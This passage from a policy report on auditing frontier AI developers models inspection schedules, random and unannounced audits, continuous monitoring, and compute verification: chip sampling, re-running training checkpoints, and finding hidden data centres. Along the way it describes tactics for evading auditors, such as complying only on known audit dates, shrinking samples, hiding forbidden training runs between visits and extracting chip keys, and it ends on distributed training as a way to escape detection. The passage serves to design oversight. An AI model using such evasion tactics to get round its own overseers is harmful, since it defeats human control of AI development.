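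An AI regulator could copy the repeat readings more easily than any other part of the Gujarat reform, and they would also give it an estimate of d. With seven developers, repeating a fifth of the audits would mean only one or two repeats a year, so it would be better to repeat a fifth of the items within every audit. If an auditor had misreported five of 20 items, a second team that repeated four at random would have about a 72 percent chance of selecting at least one of the five.

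### Rating an audit on the four questions

The ratings below are judgments, and adding them up would mislead. Auditors in the old Gujarat system could measure pollution but still failed to report most violations, because they had reason not to. A matching third-party record can make up for a very low rate of visits, as it does for Danish wages. The last row applies the questions to the skipped test from the running example, under rules like those in Illinois. An auditor can fill in a similar row for each violation it is supposed to catch, and should look first at whatever it rates as weak.

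| Violation | Physical trace | Matching record held by a third party | Evidence lasts until the visit | Inspector gains by reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understated salary, Denmark | Strong: payments appear in accounts | Strong: the employer reports them | Strong: the tax office has the report | Strong: the tax office recovers the tax |
| Undeclared cash income, Denmark | Weak: cash may leave no trace | Weak: usually none | Partial: depends on the taxpayer's own books | Strong: the tax office recovers the tax |
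| Theft from a declared nuclear store | Strong: inspectors can weigh and measure the material | Partial: shippers and receivers keep separate records | Partial: the gap lasts, but borrowed material can hide it | Partial: the inspector does not work for the plant |
| Secret underground test, 1963 | Partial: it could resemble an earthquake | Strong: other countries' seismographs | Partial: the recording lasts, but does not always settle the cause | Strong: the rival government wants to know, and might exaggerate |
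| Excess pollution, Gujarat, old system | Strong: auditors can measure it | Weak: no independent readings | Partial: the plant knows the date and can run cleaner that day | Weak: the auditor may lose the client |
| Excess pollution, Gujarat, reformed system | Strong: auditors can measure it | Partial: engineers repeat 20% of readings | Partial: the plant still knows the date of the audit | Strong: accurate auditors earn more |
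| Skipped safety test at an AI developer | Weak: the released model looks the same | Weak, unless an outside firm ran the test or supplied the chips | Partial: depends on how long the developer keeps logs | Weak: the developer chooses and pays the auditor |

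## Scheduling and targeting a limited number of inspections

The regulator's two inspectors can open only 20 of the 100 test files a year, so they have to choose which 20 to open and when. Developers will adapt to any pattern they notice, and the inspectors have to allow for this when they choose. Game theorists have worked on this problem since the 1960s. According to Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the early work came from the wish to monitor arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union.

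### The inspection game

The simplest version has one developer, one regulator and one test file. The developer decides whether to skip the test and the regulator decides whether to open the file, neither knowing the other's choice. As before, skipping the test is worth $2 million, the penalty is $16.7 million and detection power is 0.6. Opening a file costs the regulator $40,000, and suppose it values each violation it catches at $400,000. The average results are:

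| | Regulator opens the file | Regulator leaves it closed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer skips the test | Developer loses $8 million, regulator gains $200,000 | Developer gains $2 million, regulator gets nothing |
| Developer runs the test | Developer gets nothing, regulator loses $40,000 | Neither gains or loses |

If the regulator always opened the file, the developer would always run the test, and opening the file would waste money. If the regulator never opened it, the developer would always skip the test, which would give the regulator a reason to start looking. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

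The developer is indifferent at the break-even rate:

r = g / (dF) = 2 / (0.6 × 16.7) = 20 percent.

The regulator is indifferent when the expected value of a catch equals the cost of an inspection. If c is that cost, B is the value of a catch and x is the share of tests that developers skip,

x = c / (dB) = 40,000 / (0.6 × 400,000) = 17 percent.

Both rates depend on detection power. Otherwise, the inspection rate depends only on the developer's gain and penalty, and the violation rate depends only on the regulator's costs and rewards. Doubling the penalty therefore halves the inspection rate to 10 percent but leaves the violation rate at 17 percent. Developers skip fewer tests at first, so inspections find less, and the regulator inspects less often until developers can again gain by skipping tests. Halving the cost of an inspection would halve the violation rate.

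Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, tested whether the size of the penalty matters when people imitate one another instead of calculating. In their model, citizens and inspectors meet at random, and each may copy a peer who did better. In an infinite population, crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles, and the penalty still has no effect on average crime. With 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, chance eventually eliminates one strategy in each group. Crime nearly always dies out when the penalty is either very large or only slightly larger than the gain from crime, and is most likely to take over at penalties in between.

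When inspectors are extremely scarce, the outcome in the model depends on how common crime is at the start. If crime is common enough to make inspecting worthwhile, all the inspectors end up inspecting and crime disappears. If it is rarer, they stop inspecting and crime takes over.

A regulator could make the same mistake after a few good years. The rest of the model is harder to apply to frontier AI. In the model, people start committing crimes only by copying others, so crime can never return once everyone has stopped. But a developer can think of skipping a test without seeing a rival do it.

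### Committing to a rate

If the regulator publicly binds itself to opening slightly more than 20 percent of the files, developers know that skipping a test loses money on average, and they run all 100 tests. If it decides file by file, it still opens about 20 files, but developers skip about 17 tests. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2016) finds that commitment also helps the inspector in a longer game, where the inspector commits by using a roulette wheel or another random device with verifiable probabilities.

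This commitment is hard to keep because, when it works, the regulator spends $800,000 a year inspecting 20 files and finds no violations. If its funders judge it by the number of violations it catches, they may cut its budget just when the policy is succeeding. A drop in the number of inspections after a year of clean results is an early sign of trouble. A statute can protect the inspection rate, and the Illinois law does this for the yearly audit but not for the share of files inspected.

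### Few inspections over many periods

Melvin Dresher posed a harder version of the problem in the 1960s. An inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods, and the inspected party can count the visits as they happen. Once the inspector has used them all, the inspected party can break the rules in the remaining periods without being caught.

In von Stengel's solution, an inspector with one visit left should use it in the current period with probability 1/(n + b), where n is the number of periods left and b is the loss from being caught as a multiple of the gain from a successful violation. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period. If there are three periods and the loss equals the gain, the probability is one-quarter in the first period. If the visit is still unused, the probability rises to one-third in the second period and to 1 in the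 third. The visit therefore falls in the last period half the time and in each of the earlier periods a quarter of the time. The last period gets more weight because an unused visit still deters violations, while an early visit leaves the other party free to violate afterwards.

With more than one visit left, the probability of inspecting now is

s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m), where s(n, m) = Σ C(n, i) b^(m−i), summed over i from 0 to m,

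and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. For two visits in 12 months and a loss of 11 times the gain, this gives 22/319, or about 7 percent, in the first month. An even spread would give 17 percent.

If the inspector commits to such a schedule, the other party complies while visits remain and violates once they have run out. With one visit a year and a loss of 11 times the gain, there is a 48 percent chance (11/23) that the visit happens before the final month, in which case the developer skips its tests after the inspector leaves.

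A monthly lottery avoids this. If the regulator visits with a probability of one in 12 every month, regardless of past visits, a violation has an 11 in 12 chance of earning the gain and a one in 12 chance of bringing a loss 11 times as large. The developer breaks even on average, and a slightly higher probability of inspection deters it in every month, including the month after a visit. The regulator still makes about one visit a year on average, but its workload varies, with no visits in about 35 percent of years and three or more in about 7 percent. It needs spare capacity or enough developers for the differences to average out. Von Stengel suggests, as an extension of his model, that a treaty could fix a frequency of this kind instead of a number of inspections.

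His best schedule is the same whether the violator plans one violation or several, and the inspector doesn't need to know whether earlier ones succeeded. This holds only if the penalty grows in proportion to the violator's gain. The American state fines have fixed maximums, so a schedule that protects routine tests could be too weak to protect the most valuable one.

### Spreading or concentrating inspections

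Concentrating inspections on an arbitrary part of a population can deter more violations than inspecting everyone at the same rate. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) gives an example with 100 citizens. Half would never commit a crime, and the other half would commit one unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose them at random, each person has a 50% chance of being checked, so all 50 potential criminals commit a crime. Suppose instead that half the population has brown eyes and half has blue, and that eye colour is unrelated to crime. If the police announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, only the 25 potential criminals with blue eyes commit a crime. Dividing people by eye colour lets the police check half the population with a probability high enough to deter them.

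If a regulator can make 100 inspections among 1,000 firms, and each firm complies only when its chance of inspection is at least 40 percent, then a rate of 10 percent for every firm deters none of them. If the regulator instead picks 200 firms at random, tells them that it will inspect half of them, and inspects none of the other 800, all 200 comply. It could deter 250 firms by setting the rate at exactly 40 percent, but it would have to know the threshold precisely.

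The advantage depends on the response curve. This table compares the two policies, assuming that firms comply only because they fear inspection. The last three rows use the curves from the earlier example.

| Response curve | Compliance with 10% everywhere | Compliance with 50% on a random fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 40% | 0% | 20% |
| S-shaped | 5% | 10% |
| Proportional | 10% | 10% |
| Early rise, then flat | 50% | 16–17% |

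Concentrating inspections is therefore a poor choice when a low rate already deters many firms. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that, for any distribution of gains from crime, police never need more than two levels of enforcement intensity to minimize crime, and that sometimes a single level is best.

Their result also requires two conditions. People must know which group they are in before they act, because a firm that knew only the average rate of 10 percent would not be deterred. They must also be unable to move their violations into the other group. The model assumes that people judge their risk correctly, whereas some criminologists explain crackdowns as a bluff that makes offenders overestimate their risk after the police have gone.

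Eeckhout and colleagues applied it to speed checks in the Belgian province of East Flanders between 2000 and 2003. The police announced where and roughly when they would use radar, and they planned these announcements at least a month ahead. The checks covered 6.5 million cars and produced 206,146 tickets. Because the timing did not appear to follow drivers' tendency to speed, the researchers could estimate deterrence by comparing speeding during announced checks with speeding at other times. They concluded that the value of the lives saved by a little more enforcement was close to its cost.

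Concentration can also help when an inspection is useless below a certain effort. Kolokoltsov and colleagues report a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour for one inspector and two inspected parties. The inspector should concentrate on one party, chosen at random, if each extra unit of effort adds more to the chance of detection than the last, and divide the effort if each adds less. Suppose an audit team has four weeks for two developers. If two weeks give a 10 percent chance of detection and four weeks give 60 percent, dividing the time gives 10 percent for each developer, while concentrating on one at random gives an average of 30 percent. If two weeks already give 45 percent, dividing the time is better.

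A crackdown is failing if violations rise in the lightly inspected group as much as they fall in the heavily inspected one. Firms may have moved their violations from one group to the other. The regulator needs a few inspections outside the crackdown to detect this.

### Random or targeted inspections

Inspecting firms with poor records more often can create an incentive to comply that the fine alone does not. Winston Harrington proposed such a scheme in 1988, and Cason and Gangadharan tested it in a laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (2006). The regulator puts firms into two groups, one with few inspections and small fines, the other with more inspections and larger fines. A firm caught violating in the first group moves to the second. If an inspector finds it complying there, it has some chance of moving back.

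In one version of the experiment, complying cost 200 experimental dollars per round. Inspectors checked 20 percent of the light group, with a fine of 50, and 50 percent of the heavy group, with a fine of 300. The expected fine in the heavy group was 150, so violating was cheaper than complying in any single round. But if inspectors found a participant in the heavy group complying, that participant had a 90 percent chance of returning to the light group, where the expected fine was 10.

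With a 90 percent chance that each round leads to another, the paper's formulas give a total expected cost of about 877 for someone who starts in the heavy group, complies there and violates in the light group. Always violating costs 1,500. If the chance of returning to the light group drops from 90 to 10 percent, the first strategy costs about 1,737 and always violating becomes the better choice. Harrington's scheme thus gets people to comply by offering the prospect of a lighter regime, an effect economists call enforcement leverage.

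This leverage makes firms with bad records comply until they regain their good standing, but firms with good records still violate. With the 90 percent chance of return, firms following the best strategy would be in the heavy group about 31 percent of the time, so overall compliance would also be about 31 percent. The average inspection rate would be about 29 percent. Even if every firm faced a fine of 300 at that rate, the expected fine would be only 88, so no profit-maximizing firm would spend 200 to comply.

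The 114 student participants, who each made 61 choices, followed the theory only roughly. With these incentives, they complied 11 percent of the time in the light group and 63 percent in the heavy group, while the theory predicts 0 and 100 percent. They violated more when compliance cost more and when the chance of return was lower, but without the sharp jumps the theory predicts. If the 11 and 63 percent rates continued indefinitely, overall compliance would still be about 31 percent, because people who keep violating in the heavy group stay there longer.

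The evidence outside the laboratory is thinner. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of the American pulp and paper industry in which regulators inspected firms more often for one or two quarters after catching them in violation. A study of Canadian petroleum storage sites found that inspections deterred later violations, but only slightly. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond 1999) shows that Harrington's results may not hold when firms differ and the regulator does not know their compliance costs. Frontier developers differ, and they know their costs much better than a regulator does. *Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation for high compliance under weak enforcement, in which an agency tolerates some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. High compliance despite small fines therefore does not show that Harrington's mechanism is at work.

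Once an inspector finds a violation, checking earlier records may be more useful than promising later visits. Cason and Gangadharan describe a tax experiment by Alm and co-authors in which an audit that found cheating led to audits of either previous or future years. Auditing future years produced less compliance, because people could cheat until they were caught and then report honestly while the extra scrutiny lasted, but they could not go back and correct previous years. An AI auditor could also check earlier records if the developer has to keep its logs.

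Firms can also learn what attracts an inspector. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated markets of 80 firms that learned by trial and error and copied profitable rivals. When the rules became clearer and easier for computers to apply, the share of firms operating just inside the legal limit rose from 36.7 to 41.1 percent, and an index of consumer harm rose from 0.175 to 0.202.

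In another version, the regulator varied its audits at random and also intervened when it saw signs of actual harm, with the same expected number of audits. This lowered the share near the limit to 38.0 percent and the harm index to 0.177. The index was 0.197 in runs without the check on harm and 0.179 in runs without the random variation. Raising the audit probability from 12 to 16 percent without either measure gave 0.196, so extra audits alone achieved little. The firms were invented, but the results suggest that a regulator should look for harm as well as for departures from the written rule. In Wang and colleagues' training experiment, targeted audits also did no better than random ones per audit.

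Targeting has gone wrong when random checks find as many violations among supposedly low-risk firms or files as targeted checks find among high-risk ones. The regulator has to keep some inspections random to learn this, and the answer may take time. If a fifth of the low-risk files contain violations and inspectors open five of them a year with a detection power of 0.6, they have a 47 percent chance of finding at least one violation in one year and an 85 percent chance over three.

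### Announced or unannounced inspections

A regulator can announce its inspection rate without announcing the dates. Developers need to know the rate for the commitment to deter them, but if they also knew the dates, they could comply only on those days.

An auditor can catch more violations with the same number of inspections by making their timing unpredictable. Suppose a developer saves money by switching off a safeguard. If the auditor checks every sixth day on a published schedule, the developer can switch the safeguard on for those days only and pass every audit while leaving it off five days out of six. The auditor could instead decide at random each day whether to inspect, with a probability of one in six, and make the same number of inspections on average. If each inspection has a 60 percent chance of noticing a missing safeguard, a developer that leaves it off for 30 days then has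 only about a 4 percent chance of escaping detection. Rotating between sites helps for the same reason, provided that the developer cannot work out the rotation.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a firm that reports a score in 12 rounds, four of which an auditor checks at random. When the auditor published the draw beforehand, the firm reported honestly in those four rounds and overstated its score by five percentage points in the others. The auditor never caught it. When the draw stayed secret, in all 30 runs the auditor caught a firm that overstated its score every round, after an average of 1.3 rounds. A firm that guessed which rounds to report honestly lasted only slightly longer, 2.1 rounds. A random schedule therefore protects against this kind of evasion only if it is secret.

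In another version, the auditor checked two dates and switched to constant auditing if it saw a suspicious gap. This did not help when the firm knew the dates, because honest reports on both never triggered the extra audits.

Announced visits still have uses. Staff can prepare records, the right specialists can attend, and the developer may correct faults beforehand, at least temporarily. Crackdowns also deter because they are announced. A regulator could announce the week of a visit but select the files to check only after its inspectors arrive. The developer could then prepare the building without knowing which files to tidy.

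An inspection programme is too predictable if sites consistently do better on announced visits than on surprise ones, as the Arizona kitchens did. Records from the weeks around a visit can also reveal the problem, for example if a safeguard runs without interruption during the visit but has gaps before and after it. Even without a published calendar, a site can learn of a visit in advance if inspectors have to request building passes two weeks ahead.

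### Periodic or continuous monitoring

Continuous monitoring raises the inspection rate to 1 in every period for whatever it measures, so the auditor can detect a violation while there is still time to stop it. If a safeguard were off for two weeks, a live record would show the outage on the first day, whereas a single random visit a year would probably miss it.

But the developer may still control what goes into the record. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, the auditor compares the reported score with the true one and allows a margin for sampling error:

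margin = 1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/n),

where m is the reported score and n is the number of cases behind it. With a score of 50 percent, the margin is 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 9.8 points for 100. An overstatement of five points stands out in a report on 1,000 cases but falls within the margin in a report on 100. A firm can therefore escape detection even if the auditor checks every round, simply by reporting on fewer cases.

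In the simulation, requiring at least 500 cases dealt with this because the auditor flagged any smaller report. The auditor would also flag a firm that honestly had fewer cases, so someone would have to review such firms' explanations. Another simulated firm calculated its score in five defensible ways and reported the highest, which overstated the true figure by about 4.5 points. A minimum sample does not prevent this, so the auditor would need to define the score beforehand.

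Constant checking also produces more false alarms. If an honest firm has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in each of 12 independent rounds, it has a 46 percent chance of at least one. Auditors can demand stronger evidence to compensate, but they then take longer to detect real violations. In the simulation with four audits, auditors took 4.2 rounds with this correction, rather than 2.7, to detect the firm that chose among five scores.

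Burnat and Davidson invented the firms and the data, gave neither side profits or penalties, and did not estimate how often real companies behave like this. Their results show weaknesses in an auditing rule, and a regulator can test its own rule against the same tricks. The regulator should be concerned if samples shrink, exclusions grow or definitions change while the reported scores stay good.

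Periodic inspections let an auditor investigate what automatic monitoring misses. An automatic feed might show every day that a developer has uploaded test results, but not that someone copied them from an earlier model. Continuous monitoring is probably better for simple conditions that can change quickly, such as whether a safeguard is running, and periodic inspection for questions that need judgment.

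### Drawing lots among firms and within them

When an industry has thousands of firms, it makes sense for the regulator to choose at random which ones to inspect. It cannot visit them all, but a random fifth still includes hundreds of firms, enough to give a good estimate of conduct across the industry. A random crackdown can be worthwhile even though most firms escape it, as long as no single violation does enormous harm.

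If a regulator inspects a random fifth of five frontier developers each year, it inspects one company. Announcing the draw would let the other four know they won't be inspected that year, and any of them might be about to release the most dangerous model. The developer that was drawn could reasonably complain that only it was delayed. Keeping the draw secret would prevent the others from knowing they had been passed over, but each developer would still have a 33 percent chance of going five years without an inspection. The regulator would also learn little about the four companies it didn't inspect that year.

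The inspectors would do better to visit all five developers each year and open four files at each, chosen at random on the day of the visit. This keeps each file's chance of being inspected the same while ensuring that every developer is inspected every year.

The regulator can use different rates for different kinds of file. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, model a lender that publishes a separate checking rate for each claim an applicant makes. In their example, earning a credential honestly costs 0.6, faking an asset statement costs 0.2 and faking income costs 0.3. Being caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than being accepted. If the lender detects 5 percent of fakes, a false asset statement has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, which is less than the cost of earning the credential. At 40 percent, faking either claim costs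 at least 1.0, so honesty costs less. Detection rates of 20 percent for assets and 15 percent for income would be enough. Because checks also wrongly accuse some honest applicants, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that the best rate is the lowest one that deters faking.

Their model concerns individuals, but a regulator of developers can set rates in the same way. Suppose a developer loses $10 million on average when inspectors open a bad file. Deterring it from skipping a test then requires an inspection rate of 20 percent if skipping is worth $2 million, and 100 percent if skipping is worth $10 million. If each of the five developers has one file of the $10 million kind and 19 of the $2 million kind, inspectors would open all five of the $10 million files and 19 of the other 95, or 24 in total. Two inspectors can manage only 20, but applying the higher rate to every file would require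 opening all 100.

A crackdown works less well inside a firm than among firms, because the firm can move its violations. If the auditor announces that it will examine only cybersecurity tests this year, the developer can put less effort into biological ones. Every category should therefore have some chance of inspection. Developers should also give the regulator a complete list of their files before inspectors randomly select which ones to examine, so that they cannot remove a file once it is chosen. Random selection is no longer working if developers keep adding files to the list late, or if the selected files are repeatedly unavailable.

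## Setting inspection rates for compute audits

A compute audit needs a separate inspection rate for each kind of violation, because no single check detects them all. The main violations are chips missing from a declared site, a forbidden training run on declared chips, and an undeclared site.

### Chips missing from a declared site

Suppose a developer has declared 100,000 AI chips at one site and has secretly moved some of them elsewhere. Inspectors choose chips at random from the declared list and check that each is in its rack. The sampling formula gives the number of checks they need:

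| Chips missing from 100,000 | Checks for a 50% chance of finding one gap | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70 | 230 | 460 |
| 100 | 690 | 2,280 | 4,500 |
| 10 | 6,700 | 20,600 | 36,900 |

The number of random checks an inspector needs depends mainly on the share of chips missing, rather than on the size of the site. If 1 percent of the chips are missing, about 230 checks give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, even at a site with a million chips and 10,000 missing.

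The size of the diversion that inspectors should look for depends on what someone could do with the chips. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimates that 544 Nvidia GH200 chips spread over 34 small sites could perform 10²⁵ training calculations in about two years. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than that amount poses systemic risk. Inspectors would need to check about 420 chips for a 90 percent chance of noticing that 544 were missing. Only 32 chips would be needed for 10²⁴ calculations, the limit in one proposed treaty, and inspectors would have to check about 6,900 chips for the same chance of noticing the loss.

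These figures depend on inspectors recognising a dummy put in place of a missing chip. To detect dummies, inspectors can send each chip a random number to sign with a secret key stored inside it. A dummy cannot produce the signature unless someone has extracted the real chip's key.

Inspectors also have to sample chips individually from the whole site. Suppose each rack holds 72 chips and the developer has removed about 1,000 chips by replacing 14 whole racks with dummies. Inspectors who save time by checking 230 chips in four neighbouring racks have only a 4 percent chance of opening a dummy rack.

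A chip count can go out of date as soon as the inspectors leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore combine an initial count with security cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips stay in the building. An unbroken camera record would let inspectors skip most recounts, and a gap would be a reason to count again.

Governments check exported goods far less often than this. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security visits foreign buyers to see whether they still have the goods and use them as they said they would. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, 2026) counted 174 such checks in fiscal 2024 on 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong, or about one in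 10,000. The yearly number of checks had ranged from 62 to 238 since 2020.

If the bureau chose at random, a smuggler with 100 illegal shipments would have about a 1 percent chance that at least one would be checked. But the bureau looks for high-risk shipments, and the totals cover all kinds of goods, so the rate for AI chips could be much higher. Of the 642 checks that the bureau approved over five years, 99 were still open in its tracking system, and nobody had made the visit for 23 of them. In 13 other cases, staff had not added Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results to the bureau's watch list. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors.

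The Bureau of Industry and Security has very few people to send on checks. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists 1,840 checks in 73 countries, about 88 percent of them by export control officers stationed abroad. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Export Controls Enforcement Act* (2025), a bill to station at least 20 such officers abroad, puts their number at 11, while the bureau's head said 12 in Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). These officers therefore averaged roughly 140 checks each a year. An advocacy group cited reports that only two officers covered all of China, according to Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025).

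The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requested $303 million, partly to more than double the number of officers. The bureau received $235 million. Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027 impacting export controls enforcement* reports that the bureau wants $450 million and 40 officers abroad for 2027. At the present pace per officer, 40 officers would make between 5,400 and 5,900 checks a year.

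Each end-use check is a visit to a buyer, and an officer visiting a data centre could examine several hundred chips in a few days. Even the present staff could check 230 chips at each of a few large sites, provided the owners let them in. Finding the right buyers to visit is harder. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. Checks on declared buyers in China would presumably have missed goods whose declared buyers were elsewhere.

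Automatic location checks could raise the inspection rate to nearly 1. A server in a known place sends a challenge to the chip and times the signed reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Slow cables can only make it look farther away than it is. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore is therefore not in Beijing, unless someone has extracted its key and is using it to reply from nearer the server. Scher and Thiergart consider key extraction the main security problem, and think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before such checks are used.

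Location checks built into chips could save inspectors work even if they were imperfect. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 chips fail to reply on a given day for innocent reasons, and another 100 fail to reply because the developer has moved and disconnected them. Inspectors who draw only from the 600 chips that did not reply need about 13 checks for a 90 percent chance of finding one that has been moved, compared with about 2,280 if they draw from all 100,000. A general requirement to build location checks into chips would need new law or regulation. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export-control bills, including some on advanced chips, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

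### A forbidden run on declared chips

All 100,000 chips may be in their racks while some of them train a model that the rules forbid. To detect this, auditors have to verify what the chips did. Scher and Thiergart credit the idea of re-running part of the declared work to Yonadav Shavit, who set it out in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer declares each job, including its code, data and settings, and gives the auditor a digital fingerprint of them. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. It reveals nothing useful about the contents, but any change to the file produces a different code.
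2. During training, the developer logs the work and saves a snapshot of the model at regular intervals, as developers already do to recover from breakdowns. It sends the auditor a fingerprint of each log and snapshot at the time.
3. The auditor then picks some intervals at random. The developer cannot rewrite the records for them, because the fingerprints would no longer match.
4. On a secure cluster that both sides trust, the auditor starts from the first snapshot in each chosen interval, repeats the declared work and compares the result with the next snapshot. It should match, apart from small numerical differences between machines.
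5. The auditor adds up the time that all verified jobs took and subtracts it from the time the chips had available. Too little time should remain for a forbidden run.

Suppose a 100-day job on all 100,000 chips has 1,000 intervals between snapshots, and the developer has falsified 200 of them to hide a forbidden run. Re-running 11 intervals gives about a 91 percent chance of picking at least one falsified interval. But each interval contains 10,000 chip-days of work, so a secure cluster of 1,000 similar chips would need 110 days to repeat all 11. If the developer saved snapshots 100 times as often, 11 re-runs would take the same cluster about a day and give the same chance of detection. Storing more snapshots costs money, but here it helps the auditor far more than choosing a larger sample.

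The fifth step requires precise accounting. By Rahman's efficiency figures, a training run of 10²⁵ calculations takes roughly 150,000 chip-days on a well-connected cluster of GH200 chips. A site with 100,000 of these chips has 9 million chip-days a quarter, so the forbidden run would use less than 2 percent of its capacity. An auditor whose estimate of the work done can be wrong by 5 percent cannot rule out such a run. A run of 10²⁶ calculations would use about 17 percent, which would be hard to miss.

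The length of a training run also limits the interval between checks. Using the whole site, the developer could finish the larger run in 15 days and the smaller one in a day and a half. An auditor who looks at the chips' activity on one random day a quarter has a 17 percent chance of arriving during the 15-day run. To be certain of checking during that run, the auditor must check at least every 15 days. If analysing a check takes five days and the regulator wants to stop the run before it finishes, the auditor needs to check at least every ten days. At a detection power of 0.6, three checks within those ten days, or about one every three days, would give a 94 percent chance of detection.

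The snapshots that help the auditor also make it easier for the developer to evade a visit. The developer can save a forbidden run, load permitted work before the inspector arrives, and resume the run afterwards with very little loss. The auditor therefore needs surprise visits or a record that covers the time between visits, ideally one that does not rely on the developer's own logs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that copy the data passing between chips. Auditors would then test a random sample of the records in isolated facilities.

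Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify such use, and they want states to combine several:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept traffic between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

If three detection methods each had a 50 percent chance of exposing a violation and failed independently, together they would have an 88 percent chance of exposing it. Their failures may not be independent if a government can both intimidate staff and tamper with equipment. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, though nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until much more research is done. One unsolved problem is how to recognise code and data designed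 to fool an auditor who re-runs only part of the work.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show who used which chips and for how long. But there is no working prototype of a meter inside a chip that counts calculations for a regulator. Ansari cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to deploy widely enough. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. A regulator that starts soon should therefore plan for more inspectors than it will eventually need.

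### Undeclared sites

Random inspection is a poor way to find a hidden data centre because the site isn't on any list the regulator can sample from. If it could be in any of 10,000 buildings and inspectors visited 100 at random, they would have a 1 percent chance of finding it. Inspectors need information that narrows down the possible buildings.

Cooling equipment is usually the best outward sign of a data center. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellite detection fails for sites smaller than about 10 megawatts, which is equivalent to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

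| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Estimated data centres worldwide above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

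The 10-megawatt figure is based on one open study, in which a program classified satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, but the sample included only four of those. Intelligence agencies may well do better. The detection figures also apply only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

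Electricity records narrow the search somewhat, because a data centre uses a lot of power at a steady rate all day. But in those records a 10-megawatt data centre resembles a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a large hospital, and a 0.1-megawatt one is among millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

Another approach is to trace the chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (about 78 percent) to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That number is a very loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, since a million chips could fill ten sites the size of the one in the example. Knowing who owns the chips also does not reveal where they are.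 Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15 percent of the chips, though it was not meant to be complete.

Tracking every new chip from the factory would stop the number of untraced chips from growing. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible because one Taiwanese firm produces almost all advanced processors and only three firms make the memory they use. In principle, inspectors would then have to search for hidden sites only once, when an agreement began.

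A hidden data centre is more likely to be underground or in a disguised industrial building than underwater, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). Power and cooling would be manageable for a seabed site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, but repairs would not. Meta's training of a Llama model on 16,384 chips broke down 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, and many faults in such clusters need someone to replug or clean a cable. A rich state could install enough spare equipment to cope, but this would be expensive and slow. Heat sensors would probably not find the site once it was running, so observers would have to watch for the specialised shipyards and cable-laying ships needed to build it.

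Compute audits do not work for research done on very small clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop about half of the new methods behind two leading models. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find clusters that small. An agreement that restricted research as well as large training runs would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and searches.

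### Distributed training as an escape

A developer could avoid building a detectable data centre by spreading a training run over many small sites. Ordinary training needs very fast connections because the chips constantly exchange updates to the model. Newer methods need only an ordinary internet connection. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then sends a compressed summary of its changes, and the sites combine these summaries.

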